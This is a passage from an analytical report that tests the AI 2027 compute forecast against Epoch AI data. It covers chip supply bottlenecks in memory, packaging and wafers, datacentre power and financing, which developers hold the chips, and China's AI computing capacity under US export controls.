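Other companies reveal less. Epoch infers Google's purchases from the accounts of Broadcom, which handles the TPU's physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. It is least confident about Amazon's chips. Most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. When Epoch adds up separate estimates, their errors partly cancel, but a wrong price for a popular Nvidia chip affects every quarter in which Nvidia sold it. The one-fifth gap between Dean's projection and Epoch's estimate for 2025 is therefore too small to prove Dean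 wrong, though the data do rule out production having fallen far behind his projection.

The data cover chips that have been delivered to buyers. Some of these will not yet be in a datacentre, and Epoch does not subtract retired chips. It considers retirements unimportant for now because most of the world's AI chips are less than two years old.

### The shortages of 2025 and 2026

Dean named packaging and memory as the limits, and each became scarce in turn. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in that period. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put TSMC's capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The middle values imply that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the first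 year and 1.9-fold in the second. Dean's guess that TSMC would double its capacity was therefore much closer than TSMC's announced plan of 1.6-fold growth.

Memory became the scarcest component in 2025. US export controls had cut off sales to China, a large buyer, but American demand soon absorbed the supply. By the second half of the year, the four designers were using almost all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, because they were making more chips and putting more memory in each one. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, the later H200 has 141, and the B300, an upgraded B200, has 288.

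Dean's model does not fully account for this increase. A B300 has about twice the area of an H100 but 3.6 times its memory, so memory production has to grow faster than chip area to keep up. His difficulty factor of 1.2 reflects the problem of stacking more layers, but he makes no separate allowance for designers wanting more memory per chip. As a result, he treats memory and packaging as if they would limit output equally.

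Memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of the four designers' spending on components between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Micron estimated the market for high-bandwidth memory at $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, and Epoch uses these estimates to measure supply. The increase is close to Dean's doubling, though higher prices may account for part of it.

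By May 2026, all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reported that the shortage was likely to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines in them.

Wafer supply is the hardest part of the projection to judge. Dean thought wafers were "very unlikely to bottleneck AI chip production" before 2028. He estimated that AI chips had used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm production in 2023, and that these lines had sometimes run at as little as 70 per cent of capacity. He calculated that even if AI production doubled each year, it would need only about 40 per cent of the existing lines by 2027.

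Dean's calculation of AI's share still looks fairly accurate. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 12 per cent of advanced wafers in 2025. If their use then grows as fast as chip area does in Dean's calculation, in 2027 they will use the equivalent of about a third of 2025's production, below his figure of 40 per cent.

The spare capacity has disappeared, however. In October 2025, TSMC described its wafer and packaging capacity as very tight, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's results call. A year later, its managers said demand for AI chips still far exceeded what it could supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). TSMC wants investors to hear that demand is strong, but it has also acted to meet that demand. It is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips, according to 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. It is also building and equipping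 around 20 factories at once, up from the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

This doesn't show that wafers have limited AI chip production more than memory has. AI companies can get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they can't get more of the memory they need that way, because only AI chips use it. Epoch AI therefore calls wafers a softer constraint in 2024 and 2025, though it expects them to become a serious one over the next few years. Dean's claim was probably right for 2025 and may have been right for 2026. It looks doubtful for 2027, because Rubin and other new chips need 3 nm wafers, which TSMC is already short of.

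A chip shortage can happen even when output exceeds the forecast. In 2025, factories probably made more chips than Dean projected, but customers wanted more than the factories could make.

### What the bottlenecks imply for 2027 to 2030

Memory will probably limit chip production in 2027. If new chips keep needing more memory for their size, the number of chips will grow more slowly than memory production. Designers could put less memory on each chip to keep the H100e count growing, but those chips would be worse at inference, and a forecast in H100e would not show the difference.

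Packaging looks like the easiest of the three to expand. TSMC's finance chief said in October 2026 that the company would ensure enough CoWoS capacity for its customers (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). But packages are getting larger. TSMC now makes packages with 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and more than 98 per cent of them are usable. 周 reports plans for packages of 14 times that area in 2028, with room for 20 memory stacks. A package that large takes up about two and a half times as much of a packaging wafer as a current one, so a count of packaging wafers will overstate growth in the number of finished chips.

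Wafers have the longest delays. TSMC's second factory in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and further 3 nm factories in Taiwan and Japan should follow in 2028, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). Because dies take about 16 weeks to become finished chips, hardly any chips from these factories will reach customers in 2027. Until then, more 3 nm wafers for AI chips can come mainly from converted production lines and from supply that would otherwise go to phones and PCs. TSMC also expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027, which could free up older lines if phone makers move to 2 nm.

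AI companies can't take wafers from other customers forever. If AI's use of advanced wafers grows 1.65-fold a year from 12 per cent of production in 2025, while total production grows by the 15 per cent a year that Dean assumes, AI will use half of all advanced wafers by about 2029 and all of them by about 2031. TSMC's building programme could delay those dates. The 12 per cent excludes the processors and networking chips in AI servers, which also use advanced wafers and could bring the dates forward.

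Dean expects limited wafer supply to slow the growth of chip area from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. With efficiency still improving 1.35-fold a year, production would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.25-fold. If no chips were retired, the stock would grow from his 100 million H100e at the end of 2027 to about 660 million by the end of 2030, compared with about 1.2 billion without the slowdown. This difference of a little less than a factor of two is no larger than the uncertainty in many of Epoch's estimates of past sales.

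TSMC's outlook lies between the two rates. In January 2026, it forecast that its revenue from AI processors would grow by a mid-to-high fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If chip area grew as fast as revenue and efficiency kept to its trend, computing power would grow about 2.1-fold a year. The true figure would probably be lower, because some of the revenue growth would come from higher prices, including the higher cost of newer wafers.

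*Europe 2031*'s *Compute Forecast*, which builds on the *AI 2027* projection, looks further back in the supply chain, to the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to make advanced wafers. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the forecast assumes there will be about 700 of them by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could produce chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts of datacentres between 2026 and 2031. The forecast projects a total of about 370 gigawatts by 2031, up from 30 at the start of 2026, with annual growth slowing from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. Computing power would grow faster than datacentre power capacity because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

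## Can power, construction and money keep up?

Chips can't do useful work without a datacentre, a power supply and the money to pay for everything. By late 2026, problems with power and construction had delayed some projects but hadn't kept chip sales below Dean's projection. Money is more likely to slow growth after 2027, because the largest buyers' spending has been growing about three times as fast as the cash their businesses bring in.

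### From chips to gigawatts

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, enough for roughly a million American homes. Forecasters convert a stock of chips into gigawatts with one multiplication:

power needed = number of H100e × watts per H100e

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, estimates a total of 1,700 watts per H100 after adding the chip's share of other processors, networking, cooling and power distribution. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,000 H100s, so by this measure the run needed about 27 megawatts.

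Newer chips need less power for the same amount of work. Dean allows 1,000 watts for an H100 with its overhead, 1,700 for a B200 and about 3,300 for a Rubin. A B200 is as fast as 2.5 H100s and a Rubin is as fast as 6, so the B200 needs 680 watts per H100-equivalent (H100e) and the Rubin about 550.

At 550 watts each, the 100 million H100e that Dean projects for the end of 2027 would need 55 GW. His own figure is 62 GW, because many of the chips in use by then will be older and less efficient:

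| Year of production | H100e still in use (millions) | Watts per H100e | Power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or earlier | 4 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 2025 | 11 | 750 | 8.25 |
| 2026 | 25 | 700 | 17.5 |
| 2027 | 60 | 550 | 33 |
| Total | 100 | | 62.75 |

The same sum, rounded down, gives his figure for each earlier year too.

Dean's wattages may be too low. OpenAI disclosed that its datacentres had a capacity of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100e. That is about 1,100 watts per H100e, a third more than the average of 830 watts in Dean's figures for the same date. Epoch calculated its chip count from the power capacity and the chips' specifications, so this mostly compares two sets of assumptions. However, an estimate based on OpenAI's spending gave a similar count. If the actual wattage in 2027 is also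 a third higher than Dean's figure, his 100 million H100e would need more than 80 GW.

He expects about 50 of the 62 GW to be in the United States, where that would be less than 4 per cent of projected generating capacity. The difficulty is getting that much new power to a small number of sites within a few years.

### Epoch AI's study of the limits to 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study was the first full treatment of what might stop training runs from growing. At the time, Epoch measured the growth of training compute at fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest run of 2030 would take 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow:

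| Limit | Supply available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across linked American sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100e | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips.

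Epoch estimated the power such a run would need by scaling up from Llama 3.1-405B, which needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 GW. If runs stayed the same length, it would need about 17 GW.

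Epoch estimated that American datacentres of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity and that this supply could grow by 15 per cent a year to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and used 80 per cent of its share for one training run, the run would have 8 GW. This central estimate is only a third more than the run would need, and the estimates range from 2 to 45 GW.

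The data limit has the widest range. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, roughly 30 times as much. Developers usually increase a model's size in proportion to its data, so using all of that text would allow a run about 900 times as large, up to 8e28 FLOP. Reaching 2e29 would also require images and video, and nobody knows how much these help a model reason. Epoch left out AI-generated text, which could remove the limit but would require more computing.

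Latency is the time a computation takes no matter how many chips share it. Each batch of training data passes through a model's layers in order, and making batches larger than a certain size wastes computing power. A very large model therefore needs many batches one after another, and there is a limit to how many fit into nine months. Epoch found that this limit was still far off. It also calculated that synchronising sites across the United States would take two signal round trips, or about 110 milliseconds, so distance alone would not prevent a company from spreading a training run over several states.

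Epoch AI's later work has mostly kept the conclusion and narrowed the power estimate. In a white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. Another Epoch paper, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, extrapolated that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. Epoch's *AI in 2030* again finds that the trends can continue to the end of the decade. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown.

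The 2024 study differs from other forecasts most on supply. Dean expects AI to use more power in the United States in 2027 than Epoch's central estimate allowed for 2030. Epoch called its estimate conservative because it relied on what utilities and analysts expected and assumed no extra effort to build power stations. AI companies have since begun to build their own power stations.

### Building the sites and connecting them

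Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt datacentre takes about 2.1 years to build, from the first visible land clearing to when the whole campus reaches 1 GW. It uses satellite images, permits and company statements. Much of the analysis depends on cooling equipment, which is hard to hide and shows roughly how much power a building can use. Power estimates based on cooling can be off by a factor of two, though Epoch's were within a factor of 1.5 wherever it could check them.

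Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives build times of 1 to 3.6 years. It also lists when companies' gigawatt sites were due, including Colossus 2 in February 2026, Meta's Prometheus in May and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July. In November, Epoch's dashboard still described the largest datacentres as "approaching a gigawatt". Unless that wording was out of date, these sites were at least several months late.

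Since 2024, the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months and the record power every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The current computing record is Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100e. Meta plans to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana by January 2028. If the record kept doubling every seven months from November 2026, it would reach about 6 million by then. If Hyperion grows as planned and no larger site opens first, growth in the record would slow from about 3.3-fold to 2.2-fold a year.

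Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that compute growth will slow because larger projects take longer. xAI built the first Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while a gigawatt site usually takes years. A company can offset longer builds by starting the next site before it finishes the last. But it then has to commit tens of billions of dollars before it knows whether the previous generation of models paid off, and many companies won't take that risk.

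Epoch gave Hyperion as one example of a long lead time, and at the time expected it to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030. Meta now plans capacity for January 2028 that would need about 2 GW at Dean's 550 watts per H100e. The two dates may refer to different stages of the campus, but they suggest that a company in a hurry can shorten the lead time considerably.

The electricity grid expands more slowly than data centers can be built. Epoch's 2024 study found that new transmission lines in the United States take about ten years and often meet political opposition, that connecting a new power plant to the grid takes about five years, and that transformers can take two years to arrive. Other electricity customers also object to data centers' power deals. When Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities tried to cap the purchase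 at 300 megawatts, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs.

Companies can avoid much of this by generating power on site. Stargate and Hyperion both use gas turbines. Gas is fairly cheap, runs day and night, and can be ready quickly, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. By Epoch's 2024 estimate, a gas plant takes less than two years to build, about as long as the datacentre it supplies. But gas plants need pipelines, which the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, has named as a possible obstacle.

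Power is cheap compared with chips, so companies can afford to overpay for it. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts generation at about 7 per cent of a datacentre's cost and argues that paying double would be worthwhile if the power arrived sooner. An extra $100 billion for 100 GW would equal about 20 years of turbine makers' investment at the current rate.

This is a good reason to doubt that the price of power will stop anyone, but turbines, like memory chips, take time to arrive even when buyers have the money. The same essay suggests that skilled labour could be the worst shortage, because the supply of electricians can't be increased the way factory output can. Delays have also begun to affect spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned investment for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside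 suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The cut is small, but Microsoft had the money and could not spend it on time.

### What the computing power costs

According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows 1.49-fold. The product of the two, 5.2, is close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for only about a quarter of that growth and higher spending for the rest. At this rate, a developer that spends $1 billion on a frontier training run today will need $43 billion for a frontier run in three years.

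The cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity has also risen. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* estimated about $10 billion for the building and its equipment and $20 billion for the chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has since put the total at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Huang's company sells the chips, but recent loans point to a similar figure. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for a little over 1 GW of Google's TPU systems for Anthropic and about $10.6 billion per gigawatt for the buildings, or roughly $45 billion in all.

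Dean's spending forecast assumes a lower cost per gigawatt. He projects worldwide spending on AI datacentres of $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. He expects 33 GW to be added in 2027, which implies about $30 billion per gigawatt. At $45 billion per gigawatt, the same expansion would cost about $1.5 trillion.

Spending is already ahead of Dean's forecast. In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest $720 to $740 billion that year, by Fitzgerald's count. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Some of this pays for things other than AI. Dean estimated that AI servers made up between a third and 55 per cent of each company's investment in 2024. But the total also leaves out every other buyer, including Oracle, xAI and all of China. Epoch AI used a measure closer to Dean's definition,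 and estimated in May that investment in AI chips and datacentres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Although this is a rate and not the year's total, it means that spending was reaching Dean's 2027 level about a year early.

The extra money has bought less computing power than expected. Dean expected the cost of an H100e to fall by a fifth in 2026, but Epoch reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year.

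Dean's forecasts for a single company are also close. He projects that the leading developer will earn $45 billion in 2026 and spend $40 billion on computing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $47 billion by May. An annual rate scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so it is well above what a fast-growing company earns in the calendar year. Even so, Anthropic needed little more than steady sales to come close to Dean's revenue figure. It was not yet the leader when he made his forecast, and with its rise, two companies rather than one now earn revenue on the scale he expected.

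### Can revenue and loans sustain the growth after 2027?

The best evidence that power, construction and money can keep up is how Anthropic has paid for its datacentres. In November 2025, when its annual revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for this programme, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

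A company created for the purpose borrowed most of this money from investors. It buys the TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the equipment, and Broadcom, which profits from every TPU sold, covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the guaranteed debt, but wanted 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. The datacentres have a similar arrangement, in which Google covers part of the lenders' losses if the tenant stops paying rent.

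Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Broadcom and two investment firms plan to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of capacity through 2028. But this financing depends on a few suppliers' credit. Investors lent only $4.5 billion for the TPUs without a guarantee. Each new guarantee adds to what Broadcom and Google would owe if demand for AI fell, and they would face many claims at once while their own sales were falling.

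Google's parent, Alphabet, is also one of the companies running short of spare cash. Epoch AI compared the investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash from their operations. Since early 2023, investment had grown about 70 per cent a year and cash about 23 per cent. If both trends continued, the five companies' combined investment would exceed their cash from operations from around the third quarter of 2026, and they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. Oracle's investment already exceeded its cash from operations, and on the same trends Alphabet's would do so in early 2027 and Microsoft's in 2028. Epoch describes these dates as simple extrapolations. All five companies remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a datacentre over its life.

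The five companies have already started raising money. Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares (The Decoder, *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*), and the five together issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026 (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*). Investors have become more nervous. Alphabet's shares lost nearly $500 billion in value in one day after its October results (Love and Soper, 2026, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*). Its cloud sales had more than doubled, but growth in its search advertising had slowed. Demand for AI computing was therefore still strong, and the weakness was in the older businesses that pay for much of the construction.

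The revenue needed is large. Dean assumes that chips stay useful for about four years. Recovering one year's $1 trillion investment over that time would add $250 billion to annual costs, before electricity and staff. Buildings last longer, which lowers the figure somewhat. Epoch AI's latest revenue figures for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about $72 billion a year. Other companies use most of the world's AI computing power and also earn money from it, but the gap shows how much investors are relying on future growth. Developers face the same gamble. As Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out, they often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they'll have. They lose money if they buy too much and have to turn customers away if they buy too little, as Anthropic did with usage limits in early 2026.

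Epoch AI also argues that growth should slow even if revenue keeps rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. The leading developers can grow faster than the world's stock only while they can take over chips from other users. Once they use most of the stock, they can grow only as fast as chip production allows. To keep up fourfold growth from then on, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would spend over $4 trillion in 2029, which Epoch thinks possible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

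Financial analysts, however, expect spending to level off. Their average forecast, in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, is that the largest cloud companies will spend $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Even with flat spending, the amount of computing power bought would grow 1.49-fold a year because chips keep improving. Starting from Dean's 60 million H100e in 2027, that would bring the world's stock to about 520 million by the end of 2030, somewhat less than the 660 million that limited wafer supply would allow.

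These analysts' forecasts have been far too low before. Their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Their forecasts may be flat after 2027 only because few of them try to forecast that far ahead. A cut in spending would also take time to affect capacity, because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Much of the capacity due in 2027 was already under construction in 2026, and a loss of confidence in 2027 would mainly reduce what opens in 2029 and 2030.

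## Who will hold the chips?

American companies own most of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of all AI computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. But the companies that own chips often rent them to others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

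### Owners and users

Google is the largest owner, with about five million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only part of this. About half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also runs Google's own Gemini models for companies. DeepMind shares the other half with recommender systems, which choose the content and advertisements that people see. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e and also runs recommender systems, which outside analysts thought were using about half of its computing power in mid-2025.

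Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | Millions of H100e | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
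| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert these figures into chips, Epoch had to assume which chip generations OpenAI rented. OpenAI's power capacity grew less than tenfold in the two years, but its computing capacity grew about 17-fold because newer chips do more computation per watt.

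The resulting chip count also fits OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI cites reports that the company paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025. If its stock of chips grew at a steady rate through the year, it paid about $2 an hour for each H100e.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, but a competitor's estimate isn't very reliable. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only a little over 40 per cent of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller stock of chips unless many of them arrived late in the year. But one Amazon campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100e for Anthropic's use. Epoch's intervals for Google and Meta are wide because it has to estimate how each company divides its chips internally. DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI.

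These figures went out of date quickly. In 2026, SpaceXAI rented its entire Colossus 1 datacentre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone could therefore add a quarter to Anthropic's December stock without any new construction. A forecast of chip ownership would have missed this. Over a year or two, chip use is a better guide than chip ownership to who can train a frontier model, though ownership matters again when a contract ends or a government intervenes.

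### Testing AI 2027's forecast of concentration

If a chip takes three months to install, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. The five developers' combined 6.1 million was therefore 31 to 38 per cent of the world total. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and users of AI for recommendations, images, biology and robotics probably had most of the rest.

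In the compute supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean forecast that this would change. He expected the largest two or three developers each to use 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The middle column of this table divides Epoch's estimates by 20 million and by 16 million:

| Developer | End of 2024 (Dean) | End of 2025 (from Epoch AI) | End of 2027 (Dean) |
|---|---|---|---|
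| OpenAI | 5% | 9 to 11% | 20% |
| Google's frontier AI work | 6% | 8 to 10% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 6 to 7% | 11% |
| SpaceXAI | 2% | 3 to 4% | 12% |
| Meta's frontier AI work | 4% | 5 to 6% | 6% |
| Total | 21% | 31 to 38% | 65% |

Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would still be the leader in 2027. He gave the leading company 9 per cent of the world's stock for July 2025 to February 2026, very close to OpenAI's actual share.

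To hold 20 per cent of the world's computing power by the end of 2027, OpenAI would have to grow its own between 1.35 and 1.5 times as fast as the world's stock each year. It grew at about that relative rate in 2025, when its computing power increased more than fourfold and the world's about threefold. To hold 15 per cent, it would need to grow only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

OpenAI's plans also fit the forecast. The company internally expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Dean projected about 10 GW for the leader. If OpenAI had 12 GW and the world had the 62 GW that Dean projects, OpenAI would have 19 per cent of the total. But *Europe 2031* puts the capacity of the world's AI datacentres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, twice Dean's figure for that date. If that capacity doubled in each of the next two years, 12 GW would be only 10 per cent of it.

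OpenAI's share of computing power would probably be higher than its share of electricity, because its chips are newer than average. At the end of 2025, it had about 6 per cent of the 30 GW but 9 to 11 per cent of the H100e. If that ratio held, 10 per cent of the electricity would give it 14 to 17 per cent of the computing power. So Dean's range is plausible even with the larger world total, although his 20 per cent for OpenAI looks a little high.

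Dean's forecast for Anthropic now looks too low. In April 2026, Anthropic signed agreements for several more gigawatts with Amazon and Google, including 1 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips due to be running by the end of the year. Some outside forecasters expect Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW each by then. These agreements take years to fill, but they make Anthropic more likely to reach the 15 per cent mark than Dean expected.

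Dean's forecast was most clearly wrong for SpaceXAI. He expected it to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025 and end the year with about 1.5 million, but it had 0.62 million. His 12 per cent for 2027 was doubtful from the start, because he assumed that the company would use only its own chips and own only 9 per cent of the world's stock. SpaceXAI has since rented out its datacentres, which leaves it fewer chips for its own use. But its tenants include Anthropic and Google, so much of this capacity stays within the five and still adds to the concentration that Dean forecast.

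### How much computing power does China have?

Estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 per cent of the world total, largely because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Older Epoch AI estimate | Computing power | about 15% |
| Dean | Computing power used, end of 2024 | 14% |
| ChinaTalk | Domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips | about 12.5% |
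| *Europe 2031*, from Epoch AI's data | Power capacity of chips by owner | 11.5% |
| *Europe 2031*, from Epoch AI's data | H100e by owner | about 5% |

Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites the first figure alongside a 70 per cent share for the United States.

The two figures from *Europe 2031* describe the same chips, but China's stock looks larger in gigawatts because Chinese processors use more electricity for the same work. The figures imply that China's chips need about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else's. H100e is therefore a better unit than gigawatts for judging what China can train.

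Official Chinese figures support the lower estimate. According to Tao, data released at a Chinese industry conference put the country's AI capacity at 788 exaFLOPS in June 2025 (7.88e20 16-bit operations per second), or about 0.8 million H100e. The market research firm IDC expected capacity to reach 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of the year, which is about 1.04 million H100e, or 5 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide.

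The higher estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* implies about 2.5 million H100e. It includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but these can explain only part of the difference between the two estimates, which is about 1.5 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented capacity abroad would make up 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. That share of 2.5 million is about 0.6 million. The rest of the difference must be smuggled chips, other chips missing from one count, or error.

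ChinaTalk also estimated China's stock from the demand for AI computing, but the error could be large. This method depends on the share of installed chips working at any moment, which could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent. Each change of one percentage point in that share changes the result by about 186,000 H100e.

If the figure of 2.5 million is right, China as a whole had more computing power at the end of 2025 than any single American developer, but many companies share it. In Dean's forecast, a single national effort uses 90 per cent of China's computing power by the end of 2027, but in late 2026 DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba and others were still releasing separate models.

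### Chinese chips and foreign chips

China's chip makers are far from able to supply their own market. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory. The United States brought high-bandwidth memory under its export controls in December 2024, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. The controls can also cover products made entirely abroad with American technology, including Korean memory, so Chinese firms have to learn to make their own.

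A rough calculation shows how much China depends on foreign chips. Suppose the world makes 30 million H100e in 2026 and Nvidia accounts for 60 per cent of this, its share in Dean's estimate for 2024. Nvidia would then make 18 million, and Huawei at most about 0.7 million. China would need almost 4 million to receive an eighth of the year's output. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, could supply some of the difference, but most of it would have to be foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent.

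Buying advanced American chips legally became slightly easier for China in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200, which is as fast as the H100. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive, and require buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A 25 per cent tariff also applies.

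By May, the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the buyers had held back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wants them to use domestic chips and reportedly fears hidden vulnerabilities in American ones. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and similar chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. It stopped shipping them in November without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

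Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). They would have more than half the computing power of the roughly 1 million H100e in the lower estimate of China's stock. The number may be too high, because at $25,000 each the chips would cost $15 billion, more than six times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter.

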